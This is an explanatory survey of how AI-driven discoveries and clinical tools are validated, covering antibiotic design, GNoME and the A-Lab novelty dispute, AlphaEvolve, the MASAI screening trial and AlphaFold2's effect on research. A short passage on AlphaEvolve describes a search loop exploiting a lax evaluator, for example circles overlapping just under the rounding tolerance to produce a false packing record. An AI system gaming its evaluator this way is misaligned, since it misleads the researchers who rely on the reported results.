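*SyntheMol-RL*, published in April 2026 by Stokes's laboratory and colleagues at Stanford, presents a model intended to design only molecules that chemists can make. It builds them from about 150,000 chemical building blocks using 50 reactions, which allow some 46 billion combinations. The team made 79 of the designs. Thirteen were potent against bacteria in the dish, seven of those were unlike known antibiotics, and one, synthecin, controlled a drug-resistant wound infection in mice.

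| | Molecules searched or generated | Tested | Active in the dish | Shown to work in mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drug candidates (2020) | 6,111 | 99 | 51 | 1 (halicin) |
| Online catalogue (2020) | 107 million | 23 | 8 | none reported |
| Generated designs (2025) | over 36 million | 24 | 7 | 2 |
| SyntheMol-RL (2026) | a space of 46 billion | 79 | 13 | 1 (synthecin) |

These hit rates cannot be compared directly, because the teams used different bacteria and different thresholds for "active". Hit rates also tend to be higher when chemists make compounds similar to one that already works. In *Generative deep learning pipeline yields potent Gram-negative antibiotics*, for example, 30 of 40 variants of a promising compound were active.

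Antibacterial activity in a dish is weak evidence that a molecule could be a medicine. "Bleach is antibacterial - so is fire," Stokes says in Technology Networks' *From Algorithms to Antimicrobials*. A drug also has to dissolve in the body, spare human cells and leave the body once it has worked. SyntheMol-RL selects for solubility as well as activity, but checking much of the rest still requires expensive laboratory work. James Collins, who led the 2025 project, is working with the nonprofit Phare Bio to move that project's two best compounds towards the clinic, where trials in patients would cost far more than laboratory tests.

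### GNoME and the A-Lab

Materials scientists can make a relatively easy first check by calculating whether a crystal should be stable. A compound counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds of the same elements would have lower energy. The standard calculation assumes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero.

GNoME, a narrow system from Google DeepMind, searches for crystals that pass this test. In November 2023 the company announced that it had predicted 2.2 million new structures, of which it judged 380,000 to be stable. Other laboratories have made 736 of them, according to *jiritsuteki kagaku hakken no jidai* (2026), a self-published Japanese book. That is about 0.2% of the 380,000, but the count leaves out compounds that laboratories tried and failed to make, so it doesn't give a success rate.

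The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions in 2024. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), they found little evidence that the candidates were new, credible and useful all at once. Calculating stability addresses only part of this, since a stable crystal can have no use.

A separate dispute concerns the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes compounds from such predictions. In a paper published the same day as the GNoME paper, its team reported making 41 new compounds in 58 attempts over 17 days. According to Chemistry World, machine-learning tools planned the experiments and interpreted the results, so the check was partly automated too.

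The laboratory identifies a powder by directing X-rays at it and recording the angles at which they come out strongly, which depend on how the atoms are arranged. Disorder in that arrangement makes identification difficult. A prediction may assign iron and cobalt to separate positions in the crystal, while in the real material the two metals occupy those positions at random. The ordered and disordered structures can produce almost identical X-ray patterns, and chemists may have known the disordered material for decades.

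Leeman and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's data in 2024 and concluded that none of the compounds was new. In their analysis, about two thirds were probably already-known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and other chemists had previously reported most of the rest. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues say in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) that other groups reached similar conclusions.

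The A-Lab team replied in January 2026 with *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had meant the materials were new to their prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, upheld 36 of 40 reported successes and classed the other four as inconclusive. They also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. These changes lowered the success rate from 71% to 63%, and the paper's title no longer includes the word "novel".

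In the correction, the A-Lab team largely concedes the argument about novelty. It still counts a partly disordered version of its target as a success, while Leeman's group regards that as a different material. The results remain decent evidence that a robotic laboratory can make many of the compounds on a list. The A-Lab is still running, and Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes an AI agent that interprets the lab's results and proposes the next experiments. This makes it more important to identify the materials accurately, since a mistake in one round can misdirect the next.

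Di Gianluca and colleagues applied a stricter standard to predictions from three public databases. They melted together the ingredients for 34 compounds that the databases listed as stable or nearly stable. Six formed a structure that at least one database had predicted to be stable, and two formed a different ordered structure. Three of these eight were already known. Ten others formed disordered versions of the predicted structure, and eleven separated into several substances. By the strictest standard, only three of the 34, or 9%, were new compounds.

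The calculations were unreliable. Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another. Other groups' hit rates range from none out of 15 to 15 out of 16. The highest rate was in a well-understood chemical family where the predicted compounds had a large margin of stability.

Some additional checks that are easy to run might help a lot. Eleven of the 34 targets had a low predicted risk of disorder, were stable according to one database, and held together in a simulation of their vibrations. Eight of these eleven formed an ordered structure, and none of the other 23 did. But the team found this rule by looking back at its results, so it needs testing on new compounds.

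### AlphaTensor, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Checking an answer in mathematics can take much less work than a laboratory experiment, and some checks are exact. For example, two complex numbers, a + bi and c + di, can be multiplied using three ordinary multiplications instead of the usual four (ac, bd, ad and bc). The three are ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d). The real part of the answer is ac − bd, and the imaginary part is (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd, which expands to ad + bc. Few people would find this method themselves, but anyone who knows school algebra can confirm that it always works.

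DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) looked for similar shortcuts for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. It treated the search as a single-player game. Each move adds one multiplication to a scheme, and the player wins when the scheme gives the correct product for all possible matrices, which is checked by an exact algebraic comparison. Schemes with fewer multiplications earn a higher reward, and the network improves by reinforcement learning. Every part of AlphaTensor is narrow, although the system has a goal.

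In FunSearch (2024) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, general language models do the proposing by writing computer programs. AlphaEvolve's loop, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to natural selection, works as follows:

1. A person describes the problem, supplies a simple starting program, and provides an evaluator, an ordinary program that scores solutions.
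2. A language model takes some of the best programs so far and rewrites parts of them.
3. The system runs the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
4. The highest-ranked correct programs go into a database, and the loop returns to step 2.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the ranking also preserves some variety, so the search doesn't just refine a single idea. FunSearch uses the same basic division of labour between a general-purpose language model and an evaluator that performs one fixed calculation and does not learn. The whole system is therefore narrow in what it does on a given problem, even though its main component, the language model, could do many other things. General models also write mathematical proofs without such a loop.

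A reliable evaluator makes the quality of the language model less critical, since bad proposals waste little more than computing time. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of this type that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The developers ran these tests themselves, but the results suggest that much of the performance of such systems comes from the repeated cycle of proposing and testing answers.

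But writing the evaluator can be hard. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A loop like this improves whatever the evaluator measures. Suppose a mathematician wants to pack circles into a square, and the evaluator ignores overlaps smaller than a millionth of a unit to allow for rounding errors. The search may then produce a false record, a packing in which all the circles overlap by slightly less than that.

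### Proof, experiment and expert judgement

A proof covers every case. Testing the three-multiplication trick on a million pairs of numbers wouldn't guarantee that it works for the next pair, but the algebra does. AlphaEvolve's evaluators don't always give this much assurance. An evaluator can completely verify a particular arrangement of circles, but this doesn't show that the arrangement is the best possible. A faster program may pass tests on thousands of inputs and still contain a bug. Proof assistants such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, but people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

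Chemists have no equivalent check for a drug or a crystal. An experiment covers only the conditions tested, and its result may be ambiguous. In two of the alloys that Di Gianluca and colleagues made, iron and cobalt scatter X-rays so similarly that the lines distinguishing order from disorder would have at most 0.04% of the strongest line's intensity. The team couldn't tell whether those predictions were correct. No instrument can measure novelty, either. The team initially missed that some of its compounds were already known, partly because one database had labelled a known compound "theoretical", and found out only through a later, more thorough literature search.

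Expert judgement is cheaper than most experiments, and experts can consider things that no test covers. Outside chemists found problems in the A-Lab paper that its automated analysis and *Nature*'s reviewers had missed. But experts are less reliable at predicting how an unfamiliar proposal will turn out. For one group of *S. aureus* designs, Krishnan and colleagues had a medicinal chemist pick the five best, partly for ease of manufacture, but none of the five proved feasible to make at a normal cost and speed.

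People often judge candidates before the experiment because judging takes little effort, but mistakes made at that stage are hard to see. In the search that began without a fragment, people inspected 4,831 designs and kept 90, from which the team obtained the 22 that it tested. Nobody will know whether any of the rejected designs would have made good antibiotics unless someone makes them. Stokes and colleagues checked their model's ranking for this kind of mistake by testing the 63 lowest-ranked molecules, and found two that worked.

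## Randomised trials in medicine

An antibiotic that clears an infection in mice may not work in patients, so researchers usually test it by giving it to some patients and not to others. They can test a diagnostic model in the same way, by using it for some patients and not for others.

A randomised trial tests how using a model affects patients. A computer randomly assigns each patient to care with or without the model, and researchers compare the two groups' outcomes. These outcomes reflect factors that an accuracy test leaves out. A radiologist may ignore a correct warning or, through automation bias, accept a wrong one, and a tumour found earlier may be no easier to cure.

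Random assignment matters because doctors and patients don't choose at random. Suppose radiologists switch on the AI mainly for scans that worry them. The AI group then contains more cancers to begin with, which makes the model look better than it is. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so a later difference comes from either the model or luck. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper from 2026, cites non-randomised studies in which breast screening with AI found 17% or 18% more cancers. Those figures may well be right, but they are harder to interpret than the results of a randomised trial.

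### The MASAI trial

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every 18 months to two years. Normally two radiologists read each one. The MASAI trial compared this double reading with a procedure that used Transpara, a narrow AI system that only assesses breast images. Between April 2021 and December 2022, four screening sites in south-west Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one procedure or the other. 172 women opted out.

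In the AI procedure described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious spots on the image, but the radiologists were supposed to look at the image themselves before switching the marks on.

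The system put an extra flag on roughly the 1% of women it rated at highest risk. Radiologists had instructions to call these women back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists still made the final decision, and they recalled only 39% of the women with the extra flag.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
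| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed after a clear screening | 82 | 93 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 51%, and the number of false positives barely changed. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings. (This is a count of readings and not of hours. The number of meetings at which two radiologists discussed a difficult case was about the same in both groups.)

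The trial tested a whole procedure, so it can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks, or show how Transpara would perform under another rule. Its designers deliberately showed radiologists the scores, hoping to make them more alert to high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. The way radiologists used the system may also have changed during the trial. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) analysed the first 80,033 women and found about 20% more detected cancers in the AI group, a difference that chance could just about explain. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the later, larger figure may reflect radiologists getting used to the system and trusting it more.

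It is also a single trial, run in one country with one AI system and one make of X-ray machine. Most of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and they recalled few women by international standards. Less experienced readers might dismiss fewer of the system's false alarms.

### Interval cancers

Finding more cancers at screening is only an intermediate result. The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. These tend to be more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds. Some are new, and others were visible on the earlier mammogram but the readers missed them.

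In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (January 2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The team had set out to show that the AI procedure was at most 20% worse than the standard one, and the upper limit of 18% is narrowly within that margin.

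ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) turned this into a claim that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The trial doesn't establish that. What it does establish is still worth having, since radiologists did a little over half the usual number of readings without a large rise in missed cancers.

The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 2 cm (38 against 48), or of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but many tumours appear in all three counts, so the counts are not independent evidence. Gommers and colleagues present them only as a description.

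The clearest statistical gain was in sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught. It was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without (262 of 355). Sensitivity also rises when screening finds additional cancers that would have caused no trouble, so this gain does not prove that the AI group had fewer missed cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same number as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4% (338 of 431). The extra detections alone therefore account for around two thirds of the gain.

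### Overdiagnosis and deaths

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms in the person's lifetime. Finding one is called overdiagnosis. An overdiagnosed woman with breast cancer gets surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy or drugs, for a disease that would not have hurt her. Doctors treat nearly everyone they diagnose, so they don't see what would have happened without treatment, and nobody can tell which patients were overdiagnosed. Researchers have to estimate the number from whole populations, and their estimates differ widely. The title of a paper by Chaltiel and Hill, *Estimations of overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening vary between 0% and over 50%*, gives the range.

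MASAI's totals show why the question is open. Over the screening and the two years after it, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start. Chance probably accounts for part of the difference of 65. The rest must be either cancers that the standard procedure would have found later, which screening is meant to catch early, or cancers that would never have come to light.

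When the first results came out in 2023, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre wanted to see the cancers broken down by grade and subtype, because a similar mix in both groups would make overdiagnosis less of a concern. Hernström and colleagues later provided the breakdown. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening in the AI group, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Low-grade in situ cancers, which are thought most likely to be overdiagnosed, did not increase. About half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade and so likely to become invasive. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, a dangerous type, compared with 6 in the other group.

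The European position paper interprets this pattern as a sign of real clinical benefit. That is a reasonable reading, but the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive, with 100 cases against 67. Those 33 cases make up well over half of the extra invasive cancers. A small grade I tumour may well matter to a woman of 45 by the time she is 60, but it may not matter to a woman of 74.

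Later screening rounds could help settle this. If AI only brings diagnoses forward, the group screened without AI should catch up as its slower cancers become visible. If the gap persists for many years, the extra cancers were probably harmless. The comparison works best if both groups then have the same kind of screening, ideally without AI, because AI could also find harmless cancers in the comparison group. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the method.

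MASAI has not shown an effect on deaths either. Doctors found cancer in 775 of the women, and most women with early breast cancer live for many years, so a difference in deaths would take a long time to appear and might be too small for a trial of this size to detect. The two groups had almost the same number of cancers that had already reached stage 2 or beyond at screening, at 73 and 76. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, praised the trial's design in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), but noted that the trial had not evaluated long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness.

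The main outcome of another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, is somewhat closer to what patients care about. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that an AI tool scores mammograms that radiologists have already cleared. Women with scores in the top 6.9% can join the trial, which offers an MRI to some of them at random. The researchers will compare how many women in each group have advanced cancer within 27 months.

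### Polyp detection in colonoscopy

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas with the strongest evidence of benefit. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes any polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer over years. A detection model analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides whether to remove it.

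*Real-time automatic detection system increases colonoscopic polyp and adenoma detection rates* (Wang, Berzin and colleagues, 2019) reports an early trial that randomly assigned 1,058 patients in China to colonoscopy with or without a model that detects polyps in real time. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 29.1% of patients with the model and 20.3% without it. Nearly all of the clear improvement was in tiny adenomas. Doctors found 185 of these with the model and 102 without it. The difference in larger adenomas, 77 against 58, could have been due to chance. Doctors using the model also found more than twice as many hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless.

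Later trials had similar results. Hassan, Spadaccini and colleagues (2023) pooled 21 of them, with 18,232 patients, in *Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy*. Computer-aided detection raised the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma from 35.9% to 44.0%. The number of advanced growths found, those most likely to become cancer, hardly changed, while doctors removed about 50% more polyps that turned out not to be adenomas or cancers.

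So the model does what its developers built it to do. It is much less certain whether it prevents cancer, because most tiny adenomas never become cancerous and these trials ended long before any cancers would have appeared. The trials were also too short to show whether doctors who get used to the boxes become worse at finding polyps without them.

### Warnings that did not help

The Hypotension Prediction Index is a machine-learning model that analyses the shape of a patient's blood-pressure wave during surgery and warns the anaesthetist when the pressure is likely to fall too low. Low pressure during surgery is associated with kidney and heart damage, so a few minutes' warning ought to help.

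Maheshwari, Shimada and colleagues (2020) tested predictive warnings of low blood pressure with 214 surgical patients in *Hypotension Prediction Index for Prevention of Hypotension during Moderate- to High-risk Noncardiac Surgery*. In one group the anaesthetists saw the warnings along with advice on treatment, and in the other they didn't. The researchers measured how far and for how long each patient's pressure fell below a danger threshold, and the median was identical in the two groups. Anaesthetists gave no treatment after half of the warnings. The researchers thought that the warnings may have given too little notice, that the advice may have been too complicated, or that anaesthetists may have ignored it.

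This was a pilot study, and a smaller Dutch trial published the same year found a large reduction in low blood pressure. But that reduction alone does not show that patients were better off. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor et al., 2025) instead examined kidney damage in 917 patients at Spanish hospitals. About 6% of patients in the group with the index had moderate or severe kidney injury after surgery, compared with about 7% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

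### Rentosertib

Randomised trials can also test what a model has produced. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs, and existing drugs can slow it but not reverse it. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to identify a protein, TNIK, as a possible cause of the scarring, then used generative AI to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks TNIK.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a small phase 2a trial that mainly tested safety. It randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, with 17 or 18 patients in each group. In the three drug groups, 72% to 83% of patients had an adverse event, compared with 71% on the placebo. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

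The result that attracted attention was a secondary one, the amount of air patients could force out after a full breath. At the highest dose this rose by an average of 98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), while in the placebo group it fell by 20.3 ml (from a fall of 116.1 to a rise of 75.6). The difference is about 119 ml, but a rough calculation from these figures gives a confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 250 ml. The researchers also tested three doses, which made it more likely that at least one would show a good result by chance. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, the data on quality of life were largely inconclusive.

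The first patient in a larger trial received a dose in September 2026. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) gives a target of 320 patients, who will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* adds that 47 Chinese centres are taking part and that the main outcome is the yearly loss of lung capacity. The trial's lead investigator, quoted by Insilico Medicine (2026), expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

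Even a clear success would be weak evidence about AI in general, because the trial compares rentosertib with a placebo rather than drugs designed by AI with drugs designed by chemists. To learn whether AI improves drug discovery, researchers would need the success rate of many AI-designed drugs, including those that companies quietly dropped.

### The net benefit formula

Trials supply the counts, but someone still has to decide how many false alarms one extra detection is worth. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision Curve Analysis*, proposed a formula for this:

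net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of people tested. The threshold p is the risk of disease at which treatment or follow-up becomes worthwhile. For a doctor who would order a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, but not at a lower risk, p is 10%.

The fraction p/(1 − p) follows from that choice. At exactly 10% risk, the doctor is indifferent between doing a biopsy and not. Out of ten such patients, one has cancer and benefits from the biopsy, and nine undergo it unnecessarily. For the good and the harm to balance, one false positive must do 0.1/0.9, or a ninth, as much harm as one true positive does good. At p = 2%, the same reasoning gives 1/49.

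Suppose that, in screening 10,000 people, option A produces 60 true positives and 300 false positives, while option B produces 50 true positives and 200 false positives. At p = 2%, the net benefit of A is 60/10,000 − (300/10,000) × 1/49, or about 0.0054.

| | True positives | False positives | Net benefit at p = 2% | Net benefit at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | 60 | 300 | 0.0054 | 0.0027 |
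| **Option B** | 50 | 200 | 0.0046 | 0.0028 |

A is better at p = 2%, and B is slightly better at p = 10%. Moving from B to A adds 10 true positives and 100 false positives, so it is worthwhile only if a false positive does less than a tenth as much harm as a true positive does good. The two are equally good at p = 1/11, or about 9%. Two doctors who accept the same trial results can therefore disagree about whether the new method does more good than harm, because they may weigh that harm and good differently.

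In MASAI, the AI procedure found about 14 more cancers per 10,000 women and raised about one more false alarm, so it scores higher on this measure for any plausible value of p. But the formula counts an overdiagnosed cancer as a true positive, even though the diagnosis harms the patient. If treating a harmless cancer does as much harm as finding a dangerous one early does good, the extra detections do more good than harm only if fewer than half of them are harmless. MASAI's breakdown of cancer types makes that likely but doesn't prove it.

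The benefit is harder to judge in colonoscopy, because the extra polyps that detection models find are mostly tiny and each one can lead to more frequent examinations for years. In 2025 an international panel writing in the *BMJ* weakly recommended against routine use of the models, judging the likely benefit too small for the added burden. The American Gastroenterological Association considered much the same trials that year and declined to recommend for or against the models.

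## How research changed after AlphaFold

Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2 to everyone in July 2021, along with about 365,000 predicted structures. A year later it offered more than 200 million. Because the release was open to everyone, there was no randomised trial, and economists studying how AlphaFold2 changed research have had to find comparison groups in other ways.

### Difference-in-differences

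Research changed between 2019 and 2023 for many reasons, including the pandemic and better microscopes, so a simple before-and-after comparison would not isolate AlphaFold2's effect. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) use the fact that biologists learned much more about some proteins than others from the release. About 8% of the 546,646 proteins in their sample already had a structure measured in a laboratory, so a prediction added little for these and much more for the other 92%.

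Hill and Stein counted the papers about each protein, leaving out papers that mainly reported a structure, and compared how the counts changed in the two groups, a method economists call difference-in-differences. The table, calculated from their estimates, sets each group's average before the release at 100.

| Papers per protein per year | 2017–2021 | 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure already measured (gained little information) | 100 | 60.8 |
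| No measured structure (gained much information) | 100 | 74.4 |

Both numbers fell, probably because the papers come from a database whose curators read and sort them by hand and take time to catch up. If the second group had followed the first, it would have fallen to 60.8, but it fell only to 74.4, which is 22% higher.

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed at the same rate without AlphaFold2. Their rates were fairly similar between 2017 and 2020, which gives the assumption some support. But it would fail if, for example, the curators fell further behind on famous proteins than on obscure ones.

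The 22% figure comes from dividing each paper equally among the proteins it deals with. Across three ways of counting papers, the increase ranged from 16% to 25%, and by 2024 it had reached 35–40%. The increase shrinks to 7–17% when a protein counts as already solved if someone had measured a moderately similar one.

These are relative increases, so they could reflect new research or research that moved away from well-known proteins. A rough calculation from Hill and Stein's figures suggests that proteins without a measured structure accounted for about 44% of the papers before the release and 49% after.

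By 2024, papers about these proteins were also about 50% more likely than other protein papers to cite AlphaFold2, which suggests that the program caused at least some of the shift. But only about 2% of all the papers cited it. That seems low for a program that changed research by a fifth, but Hill and Stein think many biologists may use the predictions without citing them.

One paper in their data shows how a prediction can help. The biochemist Andrea Pauli knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer for fertilisation, but not how it recognises sperm. AlphaFold2 predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. The prediction led her team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together and bind to Bouncer, and their experiments supported the idea.

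### Which structures laboratories measure

Hill and Stein found no decline up to early 2024 in the number of structures that laboratories deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, even though laboratories could now download predictions. Leading journals also published about as many measured structures as before. Over 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after AlphaFold's release, so laboratories weren't just finishing old projects.

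Structural biologists still have scientific reasons to measure protein structures, though some may also prefer to keep doing the work they trained for. Terwilliger and colleagues compared about 100 predictions with measured structures and estimated that around 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold2 had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. Experiments can also show the shape a protein takes when bound to a particular drug.

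AlphaFold2 has made some of these experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, the detectors record only part of the information needed to work out a structure, so researchers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it to fit the data. Before 2021 this was difficult for a protein with no measured relative, but researchers can now start from a prediction. By early 2024, among X-ray studies that reported such a starting structure, over half of those on proteins without a close measured relative used one from AlphaFold, compared with about 10% of those on other proteins.

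Mohnen and Gans studied which structures laboratories deposited between 2017 and 2025. They measured how much usable information AlphaFold2 had supplied about each protein by its coverage, the share of its amino acids with a confidence score of at least 70. After AlphaFold2's release, deposits for a fully covered protein rose by 41% relative to a protein with no coverage. Follow-up deposits, on proteins that already had a measured structure, rose by 64%. Few proteins have almost no coverage, so it is more realistic to compare the best-covered quarter of proteins with the worst-covered quarter, which gives increases of 14% and 21%.

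The 41% rise is compatible with Hill and Stein's finding that deposits hardly changed, because their finding concerns the total, while the 41% compares well-predicted proteins with badly predicted ones. Suppose laboratories deposited structures for 100 well-predicted and 100 badly predicted proteins before the release, and for 117 and 83 afterwards. The total is still 200, but deposits for the well-predicted proteins have risen by 41% relative to the others.

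The 41% also depends on statistical adjustments. In the raw data, total deposits rose most for the proteins that AlphaFold2 covered worst. Mohnen and Gans attribute this to advances in cryo-electron microscopy, which made it easier to measure large proteins and those embedded in cell membranes, both of which AlphaFold2 tends to cover less well. Their explanation is plausible, and the raw figures for follow-up deposits agree in direction with the adjusted ones. But another 2026 study, cited by Hill and Stein, found that within narrow classes of protein, structural biologists moved away from the proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts best.

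Coverage did not increase the number of proteins that laboratories measured for the first time. Mohnen and Gans's central estimate is that a protein's yearly chance of getting a first structure fell by 31%, from a baseline of about 0.2%. They treat this figure cautiously because a test on earlier years showed that some of the decline had begun before AlphaFold2. The first structures that laboratories deposited tended to be of proteins with close relatives in the archive.

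Laboratories also deposited more structures of known proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules. They deposited fewer from protein families in which no structure had been measured, and fewer with a novel fold, meaning an overall shape unlike any already in the archive.

### The data that later models will learn from

Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on about 170,000 measured structures, and developers will train later models on whatever laboratories measure now. Mohnen and Gans worry that AlphaFold2 leads laboratories to favour familiar proteins, which will leave later models with few examples of other proteins. They compare this to the known problem that models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose rare cases, although with proteins the effect comes through scientists' choices about what to measure.

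A laboratory has little reason to prevent this, because most of the benefit of better training data goes to other people. Mohnen and Gans express the missing incentive as

(1 − θ)τ

where τ is an experiment's value to later models and θ is the share of that value that the laboratory takes into account. For example, suppose an experiment on a familiar protein is worth 12 to the laboratory now and 2 to later models, while one on a remote protein is worth 10 now and 10 to later models. If θ is 0.1, the laboratory values the familiar protein at 12.2 and the remote one at 11, so it chooses the familiar one. Counting the full value to later models, the totals are 14 and 20, and the remote protein would have been the better choice.

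Mohnen and Gans did not test whether later models perform worse, so the worry remains a prediction. Some of the change should help later models. AlphaFold3, the 2024 successor, predicts how proteins bind to drugs, DNA and other molecules, and developers of such models need the kind of structures that laboratories now deposit more often. A model trained on the new data could therefore get better at predicting how familiar proteins behave but remain poor at predicting unfamiliar folds.

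Funders could pay laboratories to measure remote proteins, but this has been expensive before. From 2000 to 2017, the US Protein Structure Initiative chose proteins from large families with no measured member. Fewer than 3% of its targets ended up in the archive, at roughly $66,000 to $138,000 per structure.

### Comparing scientists instead of proteins

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about exploration. They work for the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that did the study with Google DeepMind's support. The group says it kept control of the methods and editorial decisions, and it has published its code.

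They compared researchers who had cited AlphaFold2, or work building on it, with other structural biologists who had similar fields, locations and publication records. They also looked at researchers who had cited other prominent methods in structural biology, some based on AI and some not, to see whether users of any successful new method showed the same pattern.

After first citing AlphaFold2, researchers deposited 45% more structures relative to the baseline, and laboratories deposited 27% more. The number of structures that were the first for their protein rose by 49% for researchers and 44% for laboratories, and the odds that a deposited structure had a novel fold rose by 53% and 45%, respectively. Users of the other prominent methods mostly showed smaller increases or none.

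At first sight, this contradicts Mohnen and Gans's finding of fewer novel folds. But both could be right. Suppose AlphaFold2 users go from 10 novel folds a year to 12, while everyone else goes from 40 to 30. The users have done much better than their colleagues even though the total has fallen from 50 to 42. (Neither study estimates AlphaFold2's effect on the total.)

Cause and effect may also run the other way. A biologist who has just decided to study an unfamiliar protein has more reason than most to use AlphaFold2, and so to cite it. Comparing AlphaFold2 users with users of other new methods only partly solves this problem, because biologists may choose different methods for different kinds of project. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they can't claim to have isolated a causal effect.

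Mohnen and Gans avoid this problem because a protein's coverage doesn't depend on who decides to study it. Their study is therefore better evidence of AlphaFold2's effect on the archive, although the result for first structures is less certain because their decline began before AlphaFold2's release.

AlphaFold2 could broaden one kind of research while narrowing another. A cell biologist may need only a rough idea of a protein's shape to start studying its function, which a prediction can provide. This would lead to more papers about unfamiliar proteins but no more measured structures of them. Hill and Stein's findings on papers and Mohnen and Gans's findings on deposits fit this pattern.

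Evidence on whether AI narrows science more generally is also mixed. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson cite research by Bianchini and colleagues, who found that papers drawing on deep learning received about 10% more citations on average, but that adopting deep learning in the health sciences was associated with fewer new combinations of knowledge from different fields. In genetics, however, researchers who searched the whole genome without a prior theory were more likely to find neglected genes than those who started with a theory. These searches don't necessarily use AI, but like AI, they sift through a huge number of possibilities.

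### Citations, patents and clinical articles

AlphaFold2 seems to have modestly increased how much scientists publish. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that its users published 2.5% more papers than the baseline and received 8% more citations. The difference in citations may partly reflect how much attention AlphaFold2 has received.

The study also used patent citations as a sign of practical use, since patents often cite scientific papers as background to an invention. Papers that cited AlphaFold2, directly or through a chain of other papers, received 37% more patent citations than the baseline. The increases were 34% for laboratories and 23% for individual researchers. However, papers and researchers connected to other protein-prediction methods had similar increases, so the effect may be typical of useful new methods. Companies also keep much of their research out of patents, and many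 patents never lead to a product.

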